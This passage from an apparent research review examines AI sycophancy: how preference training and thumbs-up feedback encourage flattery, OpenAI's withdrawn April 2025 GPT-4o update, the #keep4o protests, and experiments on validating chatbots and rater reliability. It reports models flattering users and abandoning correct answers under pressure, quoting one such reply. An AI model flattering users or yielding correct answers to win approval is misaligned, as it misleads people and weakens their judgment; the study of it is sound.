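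Any sycophancy these models showed before preference training did not come from exploiting raters' approval in their own training. Raters may still have influenced them indirectly, because other language models that had been through preference training wrote much of the instruction data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence. Developers also sometimes use a model instead of people to choose the preferred answers, so the effects of preference training don't always come from human raters.

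The benchmarks have limits too. ELEPHANT counts emotional validation in reply to a request for advice as sycophancy, whether or not the person had good reason to want it. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found that none of the studies measured how people perceived the supposedly sycophantic answers.

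### Agreeing with a suggestion and giving in to an objection

Other studies point to preference training as the more important stage. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a model was more sycophantic after PPO training than after instruction tuning alone. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, think the studies disagree partly because they use "sycophancy" for two different behaviors.

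Thirteen versions of models with seven or eight billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions. A model's lead is the log-odds of its own answer over the one a user suggested, calculated from the probability it gave each option. A suggestion such as "I think the answer is B" can change the answer to B only if it shifts the log-odds toward B by at least as much as the lead.

Models that had only been pretrained already shifted toward such suggestions, and they shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who is usually wrong. Post-training made the leads two to twenty times larger, so a post-trained model may change its answer less often even though the user's suggestion influences it just as much.

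When a user said only that the answer seemed wrong, pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers. Every later version gave up more of them than the pretrained models did, starting with the instruction-tuned ones. Preference training then reduced this tendency in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

Yao's results can be reconciled with Yang's SycEval results, where the pretrained models gave up correct answers most often, if a pretrained model treats an alternative or an argument as evidence but mostly ignores a plain "are you sure?" Both teams tested Llama 3.1, the pretrained model from which Tülu 3 was built. In Yao's experiment, it abandoned no more than about 20% of its correct answers after a bare objection, but about half when the user named an alternative. In Yang's, it gave way to 59% of rebuttals, some of which included arguments and citations.

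Bhattacharjee and colleagues found two further sources of sycophancy that don't require human raters. In one experiment, they trained a small Llama model on the verdicts of an AI judge that followed written criteria for different values. The criteria for "social harmony," for example, rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." Models trained to emphasize 20 values chosen as likely to encourage agreement agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained to suppress them. In the other experiment, they did no further training but placed a short profile of the user before the question, which raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models.

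### What a recorded choice leaves open

Raters' choices probably made some models more sycophantic, but they don't explain most of the sycophancy in the small open models that researchers have been able to track during training. They could explain more of it in commercial chatbots. OpenAI partly blamed user feedback for a flattering ChatGPT update in 2025.

Even where raters clearly favored agreement, their choices show only what they approved under one set of instructions. An Arena voter who picked an answer supporting an invalid moral claim might have believed the claim, wanted sympathy despite doubting it, or had no settled view until one answer sounded kinder. Nobody later asked these voters whether they would stand by their choice.

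## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. Users who tried it before release had liked it. OpenAI's two published accounts of what went wrong show how users' approval influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it.

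### Why the tests did not stop the update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

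A small change in the reward weights can reverse what training encourages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that flattery lowers the main reward by 0.3 and raises the thumbs reward by 0.6. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the weight, flattery changes the total by 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.6 = −0.03, so training discourages it. At 40%, the change is +0.06, so training encourages it. With the drift penalty from the earlier illustration (β = 0.1), a model that flattered users in 20% of its answers before training would end up doing so in about 16% at the lower weight and 31% at the higher one.

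The update generally did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The company also ran A/B tests with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. These tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people used the model. Since OpenAI had trained the update on the same kind of ratings, more thumbs-ups could mean that the answers were better or only that the model had learned what makes people give a thumbs-up.

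Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy and were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh their impressions against positive test results, and released the update because users had liked it. It later called the decision "the wrong call."

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained that the model had become obsequious. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, a user quoted the model as writing "You are divine and chosen." The quotation comes from one user, without the rest of the conversation, but OpenAI itself said that the model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, the company changed the model's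 standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### Whether the users changed their minds

Some of OpenAI's own expert testers had doubts about the update before its release. The public critics may never have taken part in the A/B tests. OpenAI judged the update partly by its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy whether or not users like it. But OpenAI wrote the Model Spec, so a reply that violates it doesn't show that a user who enjoyed the flattery had wanted something else.

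In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This suggests that the users who liked the model at first would have grown tired of it, much as the shoppers lowered their ratings once they saw what they had bought. But OpenAI didn't publish later ratings from the users in its tests, so we don't know whether any of them changed their minds.

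The outcry could have happened without any users changing their minds. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so if one in a thousand disliked the update enough to complain, that would be 500,000 people. A small test in which most users were happy could easily have missed them.

Overall approval rates would not settle the question either. Suppose approval fell from 60% to 50% after the release. One user in ten might have switched from approving to disapproving while everyone else kept their opinion. Or 35% of users might have switched that way while 25% switched the other way. The drop could also occur without anyone changing their mind, if different people gave ratings the second time. OpenAI would need to compare each person's earlier and later ratings to distinguish these cases.

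*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that followed the same people over time, though it tested warmth rather than flattery. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a Llama model. The warmest joked, simulated emotions and shared things about itself, while the coldest was formal and distant. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated each conversation.

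At first, people rated the warm versions about 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the difference was 4 points. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers typically train on overestimate how much people will approve of this behavior later. This supports OpenAI's explanation only modestly, because about half of the narrowing came from people finding the cold versions more engaging over time, and people still rated the warm versions higher at the end. These results suggest that users of the April update might have come to like it a little less, but probably wouldn't have come to dislike it.

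OpenAI has since written this concern into its rules. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) says that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. The new text, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns against optimizing for "immediate approval" but also tells the model not to treat a guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

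### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. People protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI made the old model available again to paying users. On January 29, 2026, the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o for good, and it did so on February 13.

OpenAI had replaced the withdrawn update more than three months before the first protest, so these users were defending a different version of GPT-4o. Their posts show what some people valued in GPT-4o after months of use, but not that anyone wanted the April version back.

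*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from August 6 to 14, 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another described it as a partner in a creative business and its sudden removal as a huge blow. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their feelings in public.

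Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, covered a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Posting peaked around the final retirement. A language model sorted the posts and found an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, or for opposing changes to it, in 22,879 of them. Each post could count toward two reasons:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
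|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of the replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical value | 25.2% |
| Personalized help and shared history | 11.4% |

These are shares of posts, not people, and the average account posted almost ten times, so a few very active users could strongly influence them.

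Many of the posts also objected to how OpenAI had made the change. In Lai's sample, 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts, but the first group was not significantly more likely to express grief or attachment. The *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of breaking promises about how long the model would last and how much notice users would get. Users could make the same complaint about any product they relied on, whether or not it was warm.

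OpenAI (2026) said it had brought GPT-4o back because some paying users needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred its "conversational style and warmth." It said this feedback had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT was. It justified the final retirement by pointing out that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

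By that figure, the defenders were a small minority, but it probably understates how many people liked the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users, and even they had to select it in place of the default. For a rough sense of scale, 0.1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 would be 500,000 people, about 80 times the number of accounts in Wu's study. OpenAI had other reasons to be wary of the model. It was facing several wrongful-death lawsuits that mentioned GPT-4o, according to Engadget's *OpenAI has officially retired the controversial GPT-4o model*.

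### Finding a warm chatbot or learning to want one

These users may have preferred warmth all along and found a chatbot that suited them, and some of the evidence fits this well. The protests took place in many languages and resumed when OpenAI retired the model six months after the first removal. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users trying to recreate the model before it disappeared. A preference that lasts for months and leads people to go to this much trouble has two of the signs of a stable preference that Ghafouri and colleagues list.

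But a general preference for warmth doesn't explain why another warm model wouldn't satisfy users. People still protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, even though the company had added controls for warmth by then. The new models may not have been warm in the right way, but the user who missed Rui wanted one particular chatbot, and no one could prefer a particular chatbot before using it.

Users could have formed the preference by using the model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes one researcher's concern that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety problem. The paper suggests that the protests may have been driven by grief and not by a rational assessment of the new model's abilities. I think this contrast is too sharp, because many posts complained about worse replies or disrupted work, and people can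 grieve for something that was useful to them.

There is better evidence that conversations with a chatbot can change what people want. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. People rated the AI's support above a person's only if they had chosen the AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had originally chosen a person.

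In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day. Their preferences shifted from people toward AI only when the conversations were personal. Shi and colleagues call these choices path-dependent, meaning that earlier experiences influence them.

A shift like this could happen because people learned something about the chatbot, without gaining a new preference. Before the conversations, participants on average expected less emotional support from an AI than from a person. Some of them may have always wanted a patient listener and then discovered that an AI could be one. This explanation is less convincing if people also became less willing to confide in other people, because talking to a chatbot would have taught them little about their friends.

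Kirk and colleagues' experiment makes simple discovery less likely as a full explanation. People who discover that a product suits them should go on enjoying it, but Kirk and colleagues describe a pattern of wanting something more while liking it less. The warm versions became less engaging, and participants felt less understood by the model as the weeks passed. Yet participants also became sadder each week about the conversations ending, more so with the warm versions, and the warm versions increased people's intentions to seek AI companionship in the future.

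Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. The people posting under #keep4o were also losing GPT-4o or had just lost it, so their posts may not accurately reflect how much they had enjoyed it on an ordinary day in June.

The two explanations can both be true. Someone may start with a mild liking for friendly replies and, after a year of daily conversations, firmly prefer one model. The product helped form that preference, but the person might now express it consistently however the question is put. Taking the model away would then frustrate a stable preference that the person didn't have when they first opened ChatGPT.

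### What records of the same users could show

To separate the explanations, researchers would have to start before people become attached to a chatbot. They could show new users pairs of warm and plain replies, without naming the models, and record which reply each person prefers. They would then randomly assign everyone to a warm or a plain chatbot for six months and repeat the comparison.

Suppose half of each group prefers the warm replies at the start. If people already have stable preferences, those who picked the warm replies should mostly pick them again six months later, whichever chatbot they used. If using a chatbot forms the preference, the share who prefer warm replies might rise to 70% among users of the warm chatbot and stay near 50% in the other group.

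Such a rise could still mean that people had discovered something they liked. The researchers could test this by giving the plain group a week with the warm chatbot. If that group's share also rose to 70%, a short trial would have been enough for people to find out what suited them. If the same change took months of use, the product probably formed the preference. A final comparison after a month without either chatbot would show whether the change lasted. The shifts in Simon's experiments had faded within a week.

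OpenAI could run a simpler test for the April update. A few weeks after people gave a reply a thumbs-up, it would show them that reply again with a less flattering answer to the same question, then ask them to re-rate the original. If they still approved, the objections probably came from other people.

Outside researchers can't easily run the longer experiment with the model that people protested about. OpenAI still offers GPT-4o to developers, but Wu reports that on February 17, 2026, it withdrew the version that matched the one in ChatGPT. The latest fixed version still available dates from November 2024, several months before the April update.

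## Whether users prefer chatbots that validate them

The people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o had picked a warm chatbot and stayed with it, so they may not be typical users. In four experiments from 2026, researchers instead controlled how much a chatbot validated people, or told them that their views or actions were right. The results seem to conflict. In some comparisons people clearly preferred the more validating chatbot, and in others they liked it no more than the less validating one, or slightly less.

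### Advice about a real conflict

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as one about excluding someone, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of GPT-4o. They instructed the sycophantic version to treat whatever the person had done as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable." According to their 2025 preprint, they instructed the other version to treat it as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable.

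Participants then rated themselves and the chatbot, mostly on seven-point scales:

| Rating after the conversation | Difference made by the sycophantic version (95% interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) | −10% |
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) | +8% |
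| Trust in its integrity | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) | +9% |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) | +13% |

In the other two experiments, people imagined being in a conflict, read a single reply, and wrote a message to the other person. About 75% of those who read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read a sycophantic one.

People therefore gave better ratings to the advice that made them less willing to apologize. But the live experiment doesn't show that they wanted flattery. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts. Nobody established who was in the right, so some participants may have marked down the critical version because it condemned them unfairly. Even so, the percentages imply that participants rated its replies at about 5 out of 7 for quality.

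Cheng and colleagues also left out a neutral chatbot, because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. So we can't tell how much of the 1.03-point difference came from the sycophantic chatbot making people surer of themselves and how much came from the critical one making them less sure.

The sycophantic version had special instructions, but it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots do. The experiment therefore compared a normal amount of validation with much less than normal.

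### A choice among three chatbots

People can also choose between chatbots directly. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people described a personal situation and had three short exchanges about it with each of three chatbots. One agreed with them, one questioned their views, and one stayed neutral. The researchers added a second step to strip validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. The chatbots had no descriptive labels and appeared in random order.

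When asked which chatbot they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. The reported test statistic implies that about 25% and 20% chose the other two. People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to call its advice the most objective.

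This is better evidence of a preference for validation, because the alternatives included a chatbot that didn't criticize anyone. But the preference was measured after only three exchanges, and nearly half of the participants didn't share it. None of the three chatbots behaved like an ordinary commercial one, so people who wanted moderate validation had to choose a chatbot that gave more or less than they wanted.

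### Adding validation to an ordinary chatbot

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether people want more validation than they already get from chatbots. Each of the 1,510 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money, how much to share with a stranger, or what tax someone owed. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone or after talking to one of two chatbots. One was designed to resemble ordinary products, and the other was a more sycophantic version that differed only in an added instruction to help people feel confident about their leaning and their reasons.

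The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. The added instruction increased this to 77%. It also lowered people's ratings of usefulness by 0.07 points and enjoyment by 0.03 points, on five-point scales. About 65% of answers favored using the same chatbot again, and the more sycophantic version reduced this by 1.5 percentage points, a marginally significant drop. The researchers acted on one of these choices for 1% of participants, so people had some reason to answer honestly.

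These effects are tiny. Using the newer GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o improved the same ratings by roughly three times as much. The experiment included about 10,000 conversations, enough to make a large hidden demand for extra validation unlikely, at least for these decisions.

The ordinary chatbot also helped people reconsider their initial leanings. Without a chatbot, people who had leaned in opposite directions made decisions about 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic version narrowed it by only 0.03, which could be due to chance. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart.

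On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version left people more certain of their decisions, but they found it slightly less useful. Unlike in the experiment on personal conflicts, people slightly favored the chatbot that helped them more. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that validation may have stronger effects when a decision involves someone's identity or self-image.

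Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested chatbots that validate users less than usual as well as more. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The ordinary version had no instructions about how to treat users, an objective version put accuracy before agreement, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic.

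In separate tests without participants, the researchers asked the four versions questions about common misconceptions while a simulated user argued for other answers. The table compares the results with how people rated the versions on five-point scales, taking the ordinary version as the starting point:

| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Respectfulness | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
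| Objective | 81.9% | −0.78 | −0.64 |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.03 | −0.12 |

People liked the objective version significantly less than the ordinary one and trusted it less. The differences between the ordinary version and the two sycophantic ones were not significant. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of extra sycophancy in either direction. The ordinary version also averaged 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction, which left little room for improvement.

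Participants also didn't knowingly choose wrong answers over right ones. They discussed matters of opinion, and nobody showed them how the chatbots had done on the factual questions. They may have disliked the objective version's manner, since it was instructed to be direct and brief and to skip unnecessary praise, while the sycophantic versions were instructed to be warm. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of tone from the effect of agreement.

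In a second study, 198 people drafted emails and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. Those with the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic version, but the grades for the final emails didn't differ detectably, so they don't show that the objective version was more useful.

### A preference for a moderate amount of validation

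The four experiments fit together better if we look at what each one compared:

| Subject of the conversation | Less validating chatbot | More validating chatbot | Which people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A personal conflict | Condemned the user | Validated about as much as commercial chatbots | More validating |
| A personal situation | Neutral or challenging | Told to agree | More validating |
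| A policy question | Objective | Ordinary | More validating |
| A policy question | Ordinary | Told to agree | No clear difference |
| An economic decision | Ordinary | Ordinary with added encouragement | Less validating, by a little |

People preferred more validation when the alternative offered less than an ordinary chatbot does, but not when the alternative was an ordinary chatbot. A stable preference for a moderate amount of validation would produce this pattern. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly suggest that existing chatbots may already be close to users' "bliss point."

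To see what this implies, suppose that someone's approval $A$ of a reply falls as its level of validation $v$ moves away from an ideal level $v^{*}$, in either direction:

$$A(v) = a - c\,(v - v^{*})^2$$

The constant $a$ is the approval of an ideal reply, and $c$ is how quickly approval falls. For two replies with levels $v_1 < v_2$, the difference in approval is

$$A(v_2) - A(v_1) = 2c\,(v_2 - v_1)\left(v^{*} - \frac{v_1+v_2}{2}\right)$$

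A person prefers the more validating of two replies exactly when their ideal level of validation is above the midpoint between them. In the experiment on economic decisions, supporting considerations made up 62% of the ordinary chatbot's considerations and 77% of the more validating one's, so the midpoint was about 70%. People slightly preferred the ordinary chatbot, which would put the typical ideal just under 70%. Someone with that ideal would also prefer a chatbot that validated them a normal amount to one that condemned them, as people did in the experiment on personal conflicts.

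People who choose the sycophantic chatbot out of three may still want only moderate validation, because that chatbot may have been the closest to what they wanted. An experiment with only extreme options can't distinguish people who want some validation from people who want as much as possible.

This calculation assumes that too much validation bothers people as much as too little. The four experiments also covered different topics and didn't measure validation on a common scale. People might want a great deal of support after a quarrel and very little when estimating a tax bill. They would then have a different ideal for each kind of conversation, and each ideal could still be stable.

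### Whether chatbots fit people's preferences or formed them

People's ideal amount of validation is strikingly close to what chatbots already provide. Companies may have found out what people like and trained their chatbots to match, or people may have become used to ordinary chatbots and come to expect that amount. A third possibility is that people judge a reply's warmth against the replies that came before it, so an ordinary reply may seem cold after several flattering ones.

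Familiarity and contrast would both move a person's ideal in the direction of what they had recently experienced. If $h$ is the level of validation they have been getting, we can write their current ideal as

$$v_{\text{now}} = (1-w)\,v^{*} + w\,h$$

A stable preference means that $w$ is zero. The larger $w$ is, the more the chatbot itself has determined what people like.

Researchers could separate the two accounts by randomly assigning people to chatbots, as in the test of warm and plain chatbots. Suppose that people start with an ideal of 60%. Half of them use a chatbot at 50% for a month and the other half use one at 80%, and then everyone chooses between a reply at 55% and one at 75%. If the ideal is stable, both groups should choose the less validating reply, because 60% is below the midpoint of 65%. But if recent experience counts for half ($w = 0.5$), the formula puts the new ideals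 at 55% and 70%, and the second group should choose the more validating reply. Repeating the choice after a break would help distinguish contrast, which should fade quickly, from familiarity, which should last longer.

None of the four experiments tested this. Conlon and Schwardmann did check whether the ordinary chatbot's effect on decisions changed as people went through their ten tasks and met the more sycophantic version. It didn't, which is evidence that contrast between the two chatbots did not cause that effect. But the check covered people's decisions, not how much they liked the chatbots. In the choice among three chatbots, people were no more likely to pick the one they had tried first, but everyone had tried all three before choosing and so had similar contrasts to go on.

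Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues also ran a longer experiment, with 1,364 people over three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, and this feeling grew faster than it did among users of the neutral one. The chatbots had no access to earlier conversations, so the increase didn't come from accumulated information about the users. This fits the idea that people get used to validation and come to value it more. But other ratings, such as how good people felt after a conversation, stayed flat or fell slightly. In the earlier experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people found warm chatbots less engaging over time. Each person in the three-week experiment also rated only one chatbot, so we don't know whether their ideal amount of validation had changed.

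### What people say they want from AI

When people describe how AI should behave, they mention truth much more often than support. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analyzed written answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries who were asked to imagine giving an AI a set of core principles. About 49% asked for truthfulness, 23% for friendliness, support or similar help, and 22% for politeness, while 18% objected to an AI that was biased or tried to influence people. The figures are approximate because two people who sorted the same sample of answers agreed only moderately.

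In the experiments, by contrast, people gave their lowest ratings to the chatbot that was best at sticking to correct answers, and they trusted a chatbot more when it told them they had done nothing wrong. But they may have believed they were getting both truth and validation. In the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective about as often as the critical one, with comments such as "honest assessment." Someone who mistakes agreement for an honest opinion can value honesty and still approve of the flattery, so their rating doesn't show that they would put validation before truth if they had to choose.

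Some people knowingly ask for both, though. In the survey, one person wrote that "a false compassion would go a long way," despite saying that AI has no feelings. Others wanted an AI to validate their emotions, which it could do truthfully. People also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted expert sources, while others wanted unpopular views they thought AI was holding back.

The stated values were quick answers, even though they are about principles. The typical person completed the whole survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes, and answers to this question averaged 40 words. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe them as "top of mind" and not deeply reflective. The people who rated chatbots had the advantage of having just used one, but they didn't know what instructions it had or how it had influenced them. Neither the stated values nor the ratings are judgments on reflection,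 because people gave both without extra time or information, and nobody pointed out that the two might conflict.

Stated values can also leave out things that people only appreciate once they have them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues asked 228 people what support they would want in a personal situation, and they valued emotional support and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI. Yet when other people could choose among three chatbots, most picked the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them. As with the GPT-4o users, they may have discovered something they already valued or formed a new preference.

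### What users thought after a warning

No participants in the four experiments were told how the advice had affected them and then asked to rate it again. Cheng and colleagues explained the experiment only after participants had finished rating the chatbot, and Conlon and Schwardmann collected ratings right after each decision.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test. The researchers had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Others saw a stronger warning, which added that such agreement had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

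Both warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot's integrity, by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and made them slightly less willing to use it again. The stronger warning also lowered their ratings of the replies by 0.14 standard deviations. But people who saw a warning felt just as understood and cared for as those who didn't. Neither warning significantly reduced their belief that they were in the right, although the results are consistent with a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

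If people had approved of the advice only because they thought it was impartial, we might expect a warning to reduce their approval much more than this. But the banner described only what the chatbot might do, and people often believe that such warnings apply to others and not to themselves. Participants also saw the banner before they had formed any opinion of the advice, so the experiment compares people who were warned with people who weren't, and can't show whether anyone took back their approval.

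People can also rate advice lower without being less influenced by it. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, some people believed a reply came from an AI and others believed it came from a person. Those who thought it was from an AI rated it lower, but it affected their view of the conflict just as much.

Everyday use provides some evidence of regret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and a separate set of user ratings. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions. Some people who sent personal messages written by Claude later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me." But the researchers didn't match these regrets with the same people's earlier ratings. They also note that the high ratings could reflect a lasting wish to let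 someone else decide.

Users who notice the flattery don't all reject it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes online discussions of ChatGPT in which some people said they had lost motivation and doubted their work after realizing that their confidence rested on flattery. Others defended the validation, including someone who identified as a mental health professional. They all chose to post about the subject, so their comments can't show how common either reaction is.

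A proper test would have to show people how their own views had changed. Cheng and colleagues couldn't have done this, because they measured how right people felt only after the conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann knew which way each person was leaning before talking to a chatbot, so they could have shown people their original leaning, their final decision and, for questions with a correct answer, whether the advice had brought them closer to it. Asking people to rate the chatbot again would then show whether they still liked it once they knew how it had affected their decisions.

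## Raters who contradict their own judgments

Raters contradict themselves even when they have learned nothing new that would give them a reason to change their ratings. They defend an answer they rejected a moment earlier, give the same reply very different scores, and reverse their choices within days. These contradictions are the most direct evidence that people partly make up their approval of AI answers in the moment, though some of the evidence is weaker than it first seems.

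### Defending an answer they had rejected

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked for reasons, but in three of the 15 rounds used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. People noticed at once in only 46 of 354 swaps (13%). Counting what they said in interviews afterwards, they noticed no more than 26%. The researchers called this failure to notice choice blindness. People noticed somewhat more often when they could take as long as they liked to choose, but not when the two faces were less alike.

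Wenbin Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same thing with chatbot replies. Fifty online participants each read 20 conversations from HH-RLHF and picked the better of two replies. For ten of the choices, a new page then showed one reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Four of the ten times, it was the reply they had rejected. Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never reported one.

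In one case, the user had asked why people call Lucifer the "morning star." The participant chose a reply saying that Venus shines like a bright star in the morning, that people had associated it with the Devil, and that the association may have passed to Lucifer. The next page showed the other reply, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant wrote that it "provides specific and accurate information" and cited the claim about brightness. The claim is muddled, since Venus is the planet and the sun isn't in the night sky. The participant had rejected this reply moments earlier, so the reason can't explain the original choice.

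Only 42 of the 200 justifications drew on details of the swapped reply, while 69 drew on details of the reply the participant had originally chosen. Another 71 were too vague to match to either, such as "Good response. I like it." These counts are approximate because language models sorted the justifications, with some manual checking.

### Weak memory and reluctance to complain

People may fail to report a swap because they had no real preference, but they may also have forgotten what they read or decided not to mention the swap. The 69 justifications that matched the original choice suggest that many participants remembered something about that choice. Nine participants reported no swaps during the task but described them in a questionnaire at the end.

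Pupil measurements also suggest that people notice more than they report. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured the pupils of people choosing between photographs, because pupils widen with surprise. People's pupils widened after swaps whether or not they said anything, and the researchers conclude that people were hesitant to report what they had seen. The samples were small, and in the first experiment only 11 people provided pupil data for swaps they hadn't reported. The researchers behind the original card trick have also described an eye-tracking study of their own, but in that study pupils widened only when people reported the swap.

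Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable. Wu's participants never met an experimenter, but they were paid workers, and Wu accepted only those with an approval rating of at least 95%. Some may have hesitated to tell the person paying them that the page was wrong.

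Other raters may have remembered little because they only skimmed the replies. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 HH-RLHF comparisons so that raters had to move the mouse over words to read them. Raters were especially likely to skip the later parts of replies. Wu used fairly short replies, of up to 500 characters, but a rater who had skimmed both would still find it hard to tell which one was on the screen.

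Wu argues that it makes no difference whether people miss a swap or keep quiet about it, because rating platforms don't record what they noticed. But the participants had already chosen when the swap happened, so it could change the data a reward model would learn from only by influencing their later choices.

### When a swap changes the next choice
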